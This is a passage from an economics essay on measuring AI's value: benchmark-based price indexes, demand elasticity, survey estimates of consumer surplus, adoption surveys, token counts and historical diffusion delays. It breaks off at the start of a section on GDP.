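Even when the method stays the same, a price index can appear to accelerate because the mix of performance levels changes. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a newly reached level falls 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. An index that gives equal weight to one new level and one two-year-old level falls 19-fold a year. If a burst of releases makes three-quarters of the levels new, the index falls 38-fold a year. The measured decline doubles even though no level is getting cheaper faster than earlier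 levels did at the same age.

CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, puts the latest yearly decline at about 30-fold and describes it as accelerating. The decline may be accelerating, but price data are too noisy to establish this easily. For the science exam that Roodman and Bye also use, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 5.3-fold decline, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. If the estimates for two successive periods of about 20 months had errors of that size, the yearly decline would have to rise from 5-fold to about 20-fold for the difference to reach two standard errors. On their programming benchmark, the interval is 0.7 to 32, so prices there may not have fallen at all.

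### Do lower prices raise spending?

Cheaper AI leads to more spending only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1, meaning that a 1% lower price raises the quantity bought by more than 1%. If the elasticity is η and the price falls by a factor of 16, spending changes by a factor of 16^(η−1). With an elasticity of 0.8, spending would fall by 43%, and with 1.2 it would rise by 74%.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy the same openly available model from many providers. They compared providers of the same model as their prices changed from day to day and found an elasticity of 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22. Some of this response is only customers switching providers, and some may come from OpenRouter's software, which sends requests to cheaper providers. The elasticity for the whole market is therefore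 lower, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that price cuts probably do not raise total spending in the short run.

Demand could respond much more to falling prices over several years, because firms need time to find uses for AI. If falling prices alone had caused the growth of US computing spending in 2025, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 1.3. Alternatively, better models and new customers may have raised demand at every price.

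The estimates matter because, when the elasticity of demand is near 1, a faster price decline leaves revenue about the same, so company accounts may not show an acceleration in real output. Revenue data therefore can't be used to rule out an acceleration, and confirming one would require a price index accurate enough to detect a change in how fast prices are falling.

### What a benchmark point is worth

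All the fast growth in these figures depends on treating two AI systems with the same benchmark score as the same product. On OpenRouter, the average price paid per token stayed roughly flat during 2025 because buyers kept moving to better models. The number of tokens sold therefore grew about as fast as spending, and nearly all the additional growth in quality-adjusted output comes from estimated improvements in quality.

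Buyers seem to want more than the score measures. Openly available models cost about 90% less than private models with the same score, but they account for less than 30% of the tokens. Customers may doubt the cheaper models' reliability or privacy, or the models may be worse in ways that the tests don't capture. The value of a higher score also depends on the job. In late 2025, users paid about $1.40 per million prompt tokens for search engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation, where a mediocre model often does well enough.

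Benchmarks can also go wrong when their questions leak into the training data. Zhu removed the benchmarks flagged for this and recalculated the index. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the yearly price change moved by 0.49 in log terms, two-thirds of the 0.73 decline. The index depends on the distances between models as well as their order, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the index is reliable.

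Zhu also measured the price per completed task and found that it had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than token prices fell. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both results are consistent with a falling price for a fixed score, but a customer who always buys the best model sees little of that fall.

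Even a real fall in the price of AI can have little effect on the cost of useful work. The Federal Reserve (2026) distinguishes what AI can technically do from what it can do cost-effectively, which also depends on the cost of fitting it into a firm's systems. Suppose a job needs $1 of AI and $9 of human checking. If the AI becomes 13 times cheaper, the job costs $9.08 instead of $10, a saving of 9%. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article called the cost of checking "the price of trust" and expected it to fall much more slowly than the price of AI.

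Lighting is the classic case of a quality adjustment that works. In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus calculated the cost of a fixed amount of light, from fires and candles to electric bulbs, and found that ordinary price indexes had missed most of the fall in its price. He could do this because a lumen, the unit of light, is the same now as it was in 1800. But the first lamp in a dark room is worth more than the tenth, so the value of light to its users grew more slowly than the quantity. AI has no equivalent unit, and Demirer and colleagues warn that going from 20 to 21 on their intelligence index may not be the same improvement as going from 60 to 61.

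Applying a constant discount for these problems would lower the estimated growth rate but would not change whether growth is exponential or faster. If buyers value only 30% of the measured price decline (in log terms), a 16-fold annual fall in prices and 2.4-fold annual growth in spending give real growth of 5.5-fold a year for as long as those rates hold. But if better models find uses in more of the economy and the share rises to 50%, real growth rises to 9.6-fold a year, even though spending and the price index are changing at the same rates as before. The value of AI could well accelerate in this way, and a benchmark-based deflator would not capture it.

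Correcting for falling prices can also show a misleading slowdown just as AI begins to transform the economy. Korinek and McKelvey expect that once AI can do a large part of human work, buyers will compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's models, so the price may fall more slowly or even rise. Suppose spending growth then jumps from 2.4-fold to 6-fold a year, while the yearly price decline shrinks from 16-fold to 2-fold. The standard calculation multiplies the two, so it would show growth in quality-adjusted output dropping from 38-fold to 12-fold a year.

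## Estimating what users gain beyond what they pay

Most people who use AI chatbots pay nothing for them, so spending figures miss much of the value, even when corrected for falling prices. Economists measure the missing part as consumer surplus, which is the maximum users would have paid minus what they did pay.

Suppose five people would pay at most $50, $30, $15, $8 and $2 a month for a chatbot. These amounts give a demand curve, the number of users at each price. At $10 a month the first three people subscribe, and their combined surplus is $40 + $20 + $5 = $65.

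| Monthly price | Users | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 3 | $30 | $65 |
| $5 | 4 | $20 | $83 |
| Free | 5 | $0 | $105 |

Cutting the price from $10 to $5 lowers revenue by a third and raises surplus by 28%. A free version brings in no revenue, although users gain the most from it.

### Asking people what they would accept

Sales data cannot reveal the demand curve for a free product, so economists run online choice experiments instead. For AI the main source is Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, who proceeded as follows:

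1. They recruited American adults who use generative AI and offered each of them one amount of money, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. In return, the person would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning. Each person said yes or no to that single offer.
2. They calculated the share of people who would rather keep AI at each amount. Plotted against the amounts, these shares form a demand curve.
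3. They fitted a smooth curve to the answers, in which the probability of accepting $p is Λ(α + β ln p). The logistic function Λ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
4. They read off two figures. The median, exp(−α/β), is the amount at which half the users would accept. The mean is the area under the demand curve up to $500.
5. They multiplied the mean by the number of users and by 12 to get a yearly total.

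When people decide how much they would have to be paid to give up a service, they take into account that they would also stop paying for it. That amount therefore measures their surplus, so there is no need to subtract the price.

In March 2026, 1,908 respondents valued AI at a mean of $124.50 a month and a median of $11.48. The mean is the right figure for a national total, because the total is a sum over all users, but it depends heavily on a minority who value AI very highly. About 70% of it comes from the part of the curve above $100, where the fit is poor. The published mean and median imply that about 17.5% of users would refuse $500, but only 12% did. A curve with the same median that passed through the observed 12% would have a mean of about $100. However, the calculation also ignores any value above $500, which pushes the estimate down.

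### Adding the result to GDP

GDP counts free services at their price, which is zero. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, in *GDP-B*, propose a companion measure that adds the missing benefits (the B stands for benefits). The simpler of their two versions is:

total income = GDP + yearly payment users would need to give up the service × number of users

In 2016 and 2017, researchers offered 2,885 American Facebook users money to stop using the site for a month. They told participants that one in every 200 choices would be carried out, and checked whether the people selected stayed off Facebook for 30 days. The median user would have to be paid $42.17 to give up Facebook for a month, with a 95% interval from $32.53 to $54.47. Across 202 million users, that is $102 billion a year, which raises total income in 2017 from $19.39 trillion to $19.49 trillion. Facebook did not exist in 2003, so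 the whole amount counts as growth since then and adds about 0.05 percentage points to the annual growth rate.

Their second version also counts what people in 2003 would have gained if the Facebook of 2017 had been available. This requires estimating the price at which nobody would have used it, which they put at $2,152 a year. The second version adds 0.11 percentage points a year to growth, twice as much as the first, though both methods are defensible.

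The Facebook calculation used the median to limit the influence of extreme answers. Using the median for AI would reduce the March 2026 total from $172 billion to about $16 billion.

### Three years of estimates for AI

Collis and Brynjolfsson made the first estimate public in a Wall Street Journal article in August 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their main result, that Americans gained about $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion from it in the United States. Collis's slides in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* calculate this gain as 82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months. They describe a survey of 2,000 people at the end of 2024, in which 56% of users would have kept AI when offered $1 to give it up, 42% when offered $20 and 12% when offered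 $400.

Two repeats followed, and then Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* added a third, from July 2026.

| Estimate | Mean per user per month | Median | Users (millions) | Surplus per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | About $3 | 82 | 97 |
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 | 99 | 116 |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115 | 172 |
| July 2026 | Slightly below March | – | – | 183 |

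The first two rows have identical means and nearly identical medians, so they probably rest on the same survey answers. If so, the rise from $97 billion to $116 billion reflects only growth in the number of users. The one other survey from that period, of 502 people in December 2024, gave a median of $0.52, which is too far from $3 for 2024 to be a reliable starting point.

Total surplus grew at a rate of 0.59 a year in log terms from July 2025 to March 2026, and at 0.18 from March to July 2026. The apparent slowdown could be due to sampling error. With about 2,000 respondents, sampling error alone gives each mean a standard error of about $6, and the difference between the two growth rates is only about one and a half times its standard error.

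The user counts are also older than the totals they are used to estimate. For July 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the 48% of adults who were using generative AI in February of that year. With the August share of 55%, the July 2025 total becomes $133 billion, and the first growth rate falls from 0.59 to 0.39. The March 2026 total uses a share from November 2025, so it is probably too low as well. Sources also differ slightly on the starting figure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives $112 billion for the year before, which makes growth to $172 billion 54% instead of 48%.

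The choice of statistic matters more than any of this. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the mean rose by 27%, while the median more than tripled. Both figures can be right because typical users who hardly cared about AI in 2025 may have started to find it useful, while the most enthusiastic users changed little. So anyone who reports growth in the value of AI to users has to specify which users they mean.

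### The share that sellers keep

Revenue is a poor stand-in for surplus because the share of the value that sellers keep can change. If we call the sum of revenue and surplus total value, then in log terms:

growth rate of revenue = growth rate of total value + growth rate of the sellers' share

Sellers usually keep a small share of the value that a new technology creates. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 3% of the social gains from the major technological advances of the late twentieth century. In the 2024 figures for AI, sellers received about 7%, or $7 billion out of $104 billion. The AI share is overstated relative to Nordhaus's estimate, because he counted profits above a normal return, whereas the $7 billion is revenue before any costs.

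A changing share can produce or hide acceleration. In the first made-up case below, total value doubles every year. In the second, revenue does.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rising share:** total value | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Sellers' share | 3% | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| Revenue | 3 | 10 | 36 | 144 |
| **Falling share:** total value | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,600 |
| Sellers' share | 10% | 10% | 8% | 5% |
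| Revenue | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

In the first case, revenue grows super-exponentially, by factors of 3.3, 3.6 and 4, although total value grows at a constant rate. In the second case, total value accelerates and revenue does not. Revenue's share of total value cannot rise past 100%, so a rise from 3% can multiply revenue by at most 33. That is enough to add 0.5 to the yearly growth rate for seven years, which is longer than the whole record of AI revenue.

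Recent evidence suggests that competition will keep the consumer share high. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) analyzes card payments by 174 million American consumers. Only 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. Each provider keeps 20% to 45% of its customers for a year, and switching rises when a new model comes out. Egan and colleagues conclude that AI services are becoming closer substitutes, which limits what any company can charge unless one model becomes clearly better than the others.

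Sellers can also earn more from free users without giving them anything extra, for instance by showing them ads. Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the main feed for a random 0.5% of its users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) offered 53,083 people in 13 countries money to leave the site for a month. The median user wanted $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without them, a difference well within the margin of error. If ads on a free chatbot had the same effect, its revenue would rise while its value to users stayed about the same.

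Gains from business use are harder to trace. Suppose a law firm pays $10,000 for AI that saves it $100,000 of work. At first the firm keeps the other $90,000 as profit. If rival firms buy the same tool and compete on fees, the $90,000 passes to their clients, who may not know that AI was involved and so would not mention it in a survey. Surveys therefore miss a large gain, because businesses are behind much of the recent growth in AI revenue. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 3.5-fold in about the first eight months of 2026, while the estimated surplus of American consumers rose 6% from March to July. The two figures are compatible because they mostly describe different customers.

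### Objections and replies

Nobody received money or lost access in the hypothetical AI surveys, so respondents had little reason to think hard about their answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that any bias is probably similar in every wave, so changes in the estimates are more reliable than their levels. That is reasonable over eight months, but less so over several years in which people learn how much they depend on AI.

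The bias in hypothetical answers can be large and need not go in the expected direction. For Facebook, answers with real money at stake were 3.5 times as high as hypothetical ones, according to Collis. *How much is social media worth?* describes auctions with real stakes, in which people bid the payment they would need to stop using Facebook. This is harder to do for chatbots, because a researcher can check whether someone has logged in to one website but not whether they have avoided every AI tool for a month. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, avoided the problem by selling access instead. Participants bid for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants, and the researchers picked one assistant at random. Anyone whose bid for it covered the cost of providing it got the subscription at that cost, so participants did best by bidding what the subscription was worth to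 them.

Selling access, however, measures willingness to pay, which is usually lower than the payment people demand to give something up, partly because income limits only the first amount. Economists generally prefer the second measure for things people already have, so the AI surveys use it. That measure could mislead a growth test, because a tool that felt like a novelty in 2024 may feel like a possession in 2026, and people could demand more to give it up for that reason alone.

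Substitutes also affect the estimate. If two free chatbots are equally good and a user would need $40 to give up both, that user would need almost nothing to give up either one alone. Valuing each chatbot separately and adding the results therefore gives a total near zero, while asking about all AI tools together gives $40. The surveys ask about all AI tools together, and their results support this choice, since respondents who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than those who used one. The estimate still depends on the alternatives to AI. If the websites and help lines that AI replaces close down, people would need more money to give up AI for a month, even though AI itself is no better.

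These estimates omit some harms. People presumably subtract the harms they notice, such as wasted time, but not the ones they overlook, such as a gradual loss of skill. The estimates also omit effects on other people. For example, a job applicant may need AI only because rival applicants use it. Each applicant would then demand a high payment to give it up alone, even if they would all be just as well off if nobody used it.

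The sample may also contain too many AI enthusiasts. A quarter of the respondents in March 2026 had a paid subscription, which corresponds to about 14% of all adults, against 2.9% of consumers in the card data. Part of the gap exists because the survey includes subscriptions paid by employers and the personal card data does not. The rest is probably because people who join online survey panels use AI more than average, which would make the totals too high. The growth estimate would be wrong only if this imbalance changed over time.

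### What a usable series would need

Three surveys give two growth rates, and two growth rates cannot show a trend. A better series could keep the present question but would need some changes:

- **Population.** The same survey should cover all adults, including people who don't use AI and whose surplus is zero. The number of users and the value per user would then have the same date.
- **Amounts.** The offers should go well above $500 from the start. With the present cap, the measured mean can never pass $500, so growth would appear to slow as more people refused the top offer.
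- **Real stakes.** Carrying out a random one in 200 choices, as in the Facebook study, would show whether the hypothetical bias is changing, provided that researchers find a way to check compliance.
- **Businesses.** Firms need a separate series, because a consumer survey misses most of what they and their customers gain.

Surveying 2,000 people each quarter would give each mean an error of about 5%. After two years, the growth rate would have to rise by about 0.015 every quarter for the acceleration to reach two standard errors, nearly doubling from its recent average of 0.11 a quarter to 0.20. Surveying five times as many people would lower the required rise to 0.007 a quarter. Keeping 2,000 people a quarter and adding a third year would lower it to 0.005, with 24,000 interviews in all instead of 80,000. Other errors in the yearly totals would increase the required rise, so three years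 of quarterly surveys is closer to a minimum than a comfortable target.

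## Separating wider adoption from greater value per use

Each estimate of total consumer surplus is a number of users multiplied by an average value per user. We can split any measure of AI's value like this, and it helps to split the value per user again:

value = number of users × use per user × value per use

The growth rates of the three factors add up to the growth rate of value.

The number of users has a ceiling. About 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in spring 2026, so that share can rise at most 2.2-fold. A rise of that size over five years would add 0.16 a year to the growth rate in log terms, whereas the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at a log rate of about 1.4 in 2025. Once most people and firms use AI, its total value can keep accelerating only if use per user or value per use grows faster and faster.

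Use per user is also limited by people's time as long as they type every request themselves. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, loosen that limit because one person can run several at once. The split between use per user and value per use depends partly on what counts as one use. If people ask for the same help in ten short messages instead of one long one, use per user rises tenfold and value per use falls to a tenth.

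### Why one adoption curve cannot keep speeding up

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic curve:

N = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

N is the number of users at time t, K is the ceiling, m is the date when N reaches half of K, and r sets the speed. Differentiating gives dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), and dividing by N gives the growth rate:

growth rate of N = r(1 − N/K)

The number of users, N, always rises, so its growth rate always falls. With r = 1, the rate is 0.99 when 1% of the eventual users have adopted, 0.9 at 10%, 0.5 at 50% and 0.1 at 90%. Because the rate keeps falling, the curve bends downward from the start on a log chart. On an ordinary chart it bends upward until the halfway point, because each year brings more new users than the last. This is why reports of "accelerating" adoption are so common in the first half of an S-curve.

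A succession of new markets, or a new use that spreads among existing users, can speed up growth for a time. Suppose 100 million people gradually take up chatbots, which are worth $100 a year to each of them. Later the same people take up agents, which are worth another $1,000 a year to each. The chatbot curve has r = 1 and a midpoint in year 2, and the agent curve has r = 1.5 and a midpoint in year 6.

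| Year | AI users (millions) | Total value ($ billion) | Growth from more users | Growth from value per user | Total growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1.2 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 27 | 2.7 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 50 | 5.2 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 73 | 8.4 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 88 | 13.6 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 95 | 27.8 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 98 | 59.8 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
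| 7 | 99 | 91.7 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Growth speeds up from year 3 to year 6, when the number of users is almost flat. Someone who tracked only the share of people using AI would conclude that the boom was ending just as most of the value arrived. But the speed-up ends in year 7.

### What the adoption surveys count

Published figures for AI use in the United States run from 12% to 78%, because they count different things.

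The Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks and receives about 20,000 answers each time. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the results, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, also weights firms by their number of employees. Bick, Blandin and Deming ask workers aged 18 to 64 whether they use generative AI for their jobs (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares both surveys with the Atlanta Fed's survey of business executives.

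Ramp, which provides company cards and bill payment, counts how many of its business customers pay for AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the October figure. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers chatbot use among all adults.

| Source | Who | What counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | Firms with employees | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 25% | Late October 2026 |
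| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Firms, weighted by employees | Use in a business function | 32% | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 |
| Bick and colleagues | Workers | Any use for the job | 45% | Spring 2026 |
| Allen, from the same survey of workers | Workers | Daily use at work in the last week | 12% | November 2025 |
| Allen, from the executive survey | Firms, weighted by employees | Firm uses AI | 78% | November 2025 |
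| Kharazian | Ramp's customers | Any payment for AI in the month | 57% | October 2026 |
| Pew Research Center | Adults | Daily use of chatbots | 24% | February 2026 |

Counting firms gives a low adoption figure because most firms are small, and small firms use AI less. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but those firms employ only 27% of workers. The share of workers at firms that use AI is therefore higher than the share of firms that use it. Allen thinks differences of this kind explain most of the gap between the surveys. However, weighting by employees raises the Census figure only from 18% to 32%, less than a quarter of the way to the 78% from the survey of executives.

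The rest must come from other differences. Allen suggests that Census respondents may think only of substantial uses, and that executives may feel pressure to report using AI. About a tenth of Census respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI.

Any use also differs greatly from regular use. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs and 35% had done so in the past week, but only 12% had used it daily. St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) breaks the same survey down by occupation and finds that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, while at least half of workers use it in only 40% of occupations.

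Ramp's data track whether firms pay for AI, not whether they use it, so they miss firms whose staff use only free tools and count firms that pay for subscriptions nobody opens. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American businesses. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, warns against averaging different adoption measures or joining them into one series. He also cites a worldwide McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents report regular AI use at their organisations, but over a third of all respondents work for companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

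### Changed questions

Changing the wording of a survey question can raise measured adoption by more than a year of real growth would. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". By Allen's figures, about 9.6% did in September. The Bureau then changed the question to "any of its business functions", and in mid-November 17.3% said yes. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to have nearly doubled in two months. No single correction factor can make the series comparable, because the new question raised the figure by 159% for manufacturing but only 47% for professional services.

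The wording changed again in October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with new examples and a note that this used to mean AI. The figure went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%, so the change seems to have had little effect so far.

Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) is the best designed of the new consumer series. Its October wave surveyed 2,015 adults from a panel that Ipsos recruits by randomly sampling addresses, rather than from people who volunteer for online surveys. Epoch AI plans to repeat the core questions every month, but it changed some of them after its March and July polls, including the scale for days of use, which now stops at "5 or more days". Comparisons between October and the earlier polls therefore need care, especially for near-daily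 use.

### Is adoption speeding up?

The growth rates of these series are much closer to each other than their levels are. Adoption grew by 0.25 in log terms among workers in the year to spring 2026, and by 0.24 among Ramp's customers in the year to September. The Census figure for firms grew at about 0.40 a year from November 2025 to early October 2026.

Growth in the Census series also sped up. If we average its 24 surveys in three groups of eight, the yearly growth rate rises from 0.35 between the first two groups to 0.46 between the last two, a difference roughly twice what sampling error alone would usually produce. A single S-curve can't produce a rising growth rate, so different kinds of firms have probably been starting at different times, or new uses have brought in firms that had no reason to try AI before. In the first months of the year, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large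 Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and the actual share was slightly higher.

In the survey of workers, by contrast, quarterly growth in the share using AI at work slowed from 0.086 at the end of 2025 to 0.064 and then 0.040. Other surveys are too erratic to settle the matter. Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) reports that weekly use rose from 52% to 65% of adults between February and May. Over about the same period, Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* shows adoption outside work rising only from 51% to 55% of working-age adults.

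### Which factor is growing now

For ordinary workers, nearly all the growth up to early 2026 came from more people using AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* uses workers' own reports to estimate the share of all work hours that generative AI saves. That share rose from 1.6% in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.2% a year later, a growth rate of 0.29, while the share of workers using AI grew at 0.28. Dividing the share of hours saved by the share of workers using AI gives the saving per user, which barely changed, from about 4.9% of an average worker's hours to 5.0%, or about two hours in a 40-hour week.

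I think this is the most informative calculation the public surveys allow, but people are poor judges of the time they save. Hours saved also leave out improvements in quality and work that nobody would have done without AI. The series stops in early 2026, when agents had only begun to spread beyond programmers.

In the year to November 2025, daily use at work grew by 32% and any use by 31%, so the typical user was no more active than before. Frequency of use may have started to rise since then. In October 2026, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. No survey of the total number of users shows close to a doubling in 2026, so much of that increase must come from people who already used AI.

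The pattern is more extreme in spending data. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. In October, the median firm that pays for AI spent $16.32 per employee, while the median firm in the top 1% spent $10,200, about 625 times as much. If every Ramp customer that now pays nothing for AI began to spend like the average paying firm outside the top 1%, the two companies' revenue from Ramp's customers would rise by only about 15%. The number of adopters is therefore a poor guide to revenue, which depends mainly on how intensively a small number of firms use AI.

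Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* gives a reason to track how intensively businesses use AI: the share using it is "rapidly approaching 100%". Ramp's own index doesn't support that description, as it stands at 57% and is rising by about a percentage point a month. Tracking intensity still makes sense, though. When the article was published, the top 1% of firms spent $7,449 per employee on AI and the median firm spent $11.38. Both figures have since risen by around 40%.

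However, total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65% in October, and engineering teams still account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. The main sign of a second curve is customer support, whose share of that spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. These figures may understate growth in the wider market, since Ramp's customers increased their token spending on Anthropic's models by 0.5% in October, while Anthropic's run rate grew by 14%.

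### Why token counts mislead

AI companies often report how many tokens their models process. These counts are rising very fast, but they are a poor measure of use and a worse measure of value.

Falling prices are one reason token use is growing. In the four weeks to 23 October, Ramp's customers used 37% more tokens but spent only 9% more on them. Some of the extra tokens went to useful work, and some went to jobs that were not worth doing at the old price.

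Agents inflate the token count further because they usually reread everything they have done so far at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent that takes 20 steps reads 210,000 tokens but adds only 20,000 new ones. With 40 steps, it reads 820,000. Doubling the work therefore uses about four times as many tokens, so in log terms the count grows about twice as fast as the work. When usage shifts from short chats to long agent tasks, the growth rate of tokens can rise even if useful work grows at a steady rate.

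Token use bears some relation to value. Anthropic's Economic Index report for June (Anthropic, 2026) matches conversations with Claude to occupations, and work conversations in the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those in the worst-paid third. But the exceptions are large. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use a twentieth as many tokens.

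Counting messages has the opposite flaw, because users who switch to a more capable tool would appear to use AI less. Producing a blog post or article takes a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but a single request in Claude Code. The index also covers only Claude's users, about 30% of whom are programmers and mathematicians, compared with 4% of American workers.

Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasons that agents running without supervision would use tokens at weekends too. If usage were spread evenly, Sunday would have 14.3% of the week's tokens. Among Ramp's customers, Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work. This does not rule out a large rise in use per user, since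 one employee can run ten agents at once on a weekday. But it does suggest that the number of people at work still limits how much AI firms can use.

### Why new technologies take so long to pay off

Factory owners ran into a similar limit with the electric motor. The economic historian Paul David described their experience in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899.

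Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor, which let them build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Most owners waited to make this change until their old buildings wore out, because those were still profitable. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, four decades after Edison's power station, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

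*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, found similar delays on a larger scale. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, adoption came on average 45 years after invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. Comin's later work with Martí Mestieri found that poor countries now get new technologies almost as early as rich ones but use them much less intensively. So the first factor in the breakdown can catch up while the other two fall behind.

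Reorganising the office may be the modern equivalent of rebuilding the factory. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where the most valuable uses often involved redesigning roles and workplaces around AI. As Anthropic's customers, they probably had better experiences with AI than most companies.

AI's value can stay small for years and then grow quickly as firms redesign their work. In the made-up economy below, AI raises output by 1% in firms that add it to their existing work and by 20% in firms that redesign the work.

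| Year | Firms that only add AI | Firms that redesign | Gain in total output | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 0.4% | – |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 73% | 2% | 1.1% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 75% | 10% | 2.8% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 55% | 35% | 7.6% | 2.7 |
| 6 | 28% | 65% | 13.3% | 1.8 |

The gain grows faster than exponentially for four years, even though the technology never improves. Official productivity may dip at first because firms pay for the redesign before they benefit from it.

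### A delay or a lasting limit

Current data on AI's effects look like the first rows of that table. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

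The gap between what AI can do and what it has changed may be a delay of the kind David described, which would close as firms reorganise. It might close faster than it did for electricity, because a firm can change its software without tearing down a building. But electricity is a biased guide, because we remember the technologies that succeeded and forget those that never produced large gains.

On the other reading, the pace of AI's effects will continue to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), though they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, better models will widen the gap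 between capability and effect, and value per use will rise slowly in most jobs.

Anthropic is an unusual test because it has already reorganised around AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents that staff ran interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees did. Individual employees produced more as they took up new tools, which supports the first reading. But human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and some were building tools to monitor agents instead. If those tools can't replace careful reading, each additional agent will add less value per employee than the last.

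We can distinguish the two readings by following the same firms for several years. If the gap is a delay, value per user should keep rising after a firm redesigns its work, even when models barely improve, and firms that redesigned early should pull ahead. If the limit is lasting, gains should level off soon after the redesign, remain largest in work that is easy to check, and increase little in other work as models improve. Ramp's department data could provide an early hint. Customer support is a reasonable test because the work is fairly open-ended and firms can measure whether they solved a customer's problem. Continued growth there over the next year, with fewer staff hours per solved problem, would favour the delay reading.

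## Reading productivity and GDP statistics

If AI's effects are only delayed, they should eventually raise productivity across the whole economy. Official statistics cover nearly every business, follow similar rules from one decade to the next and come out on a fixed schedule. But AI's effects are hard to find in them, and confirming a change in growth can take many years.

### How AI enters GDP

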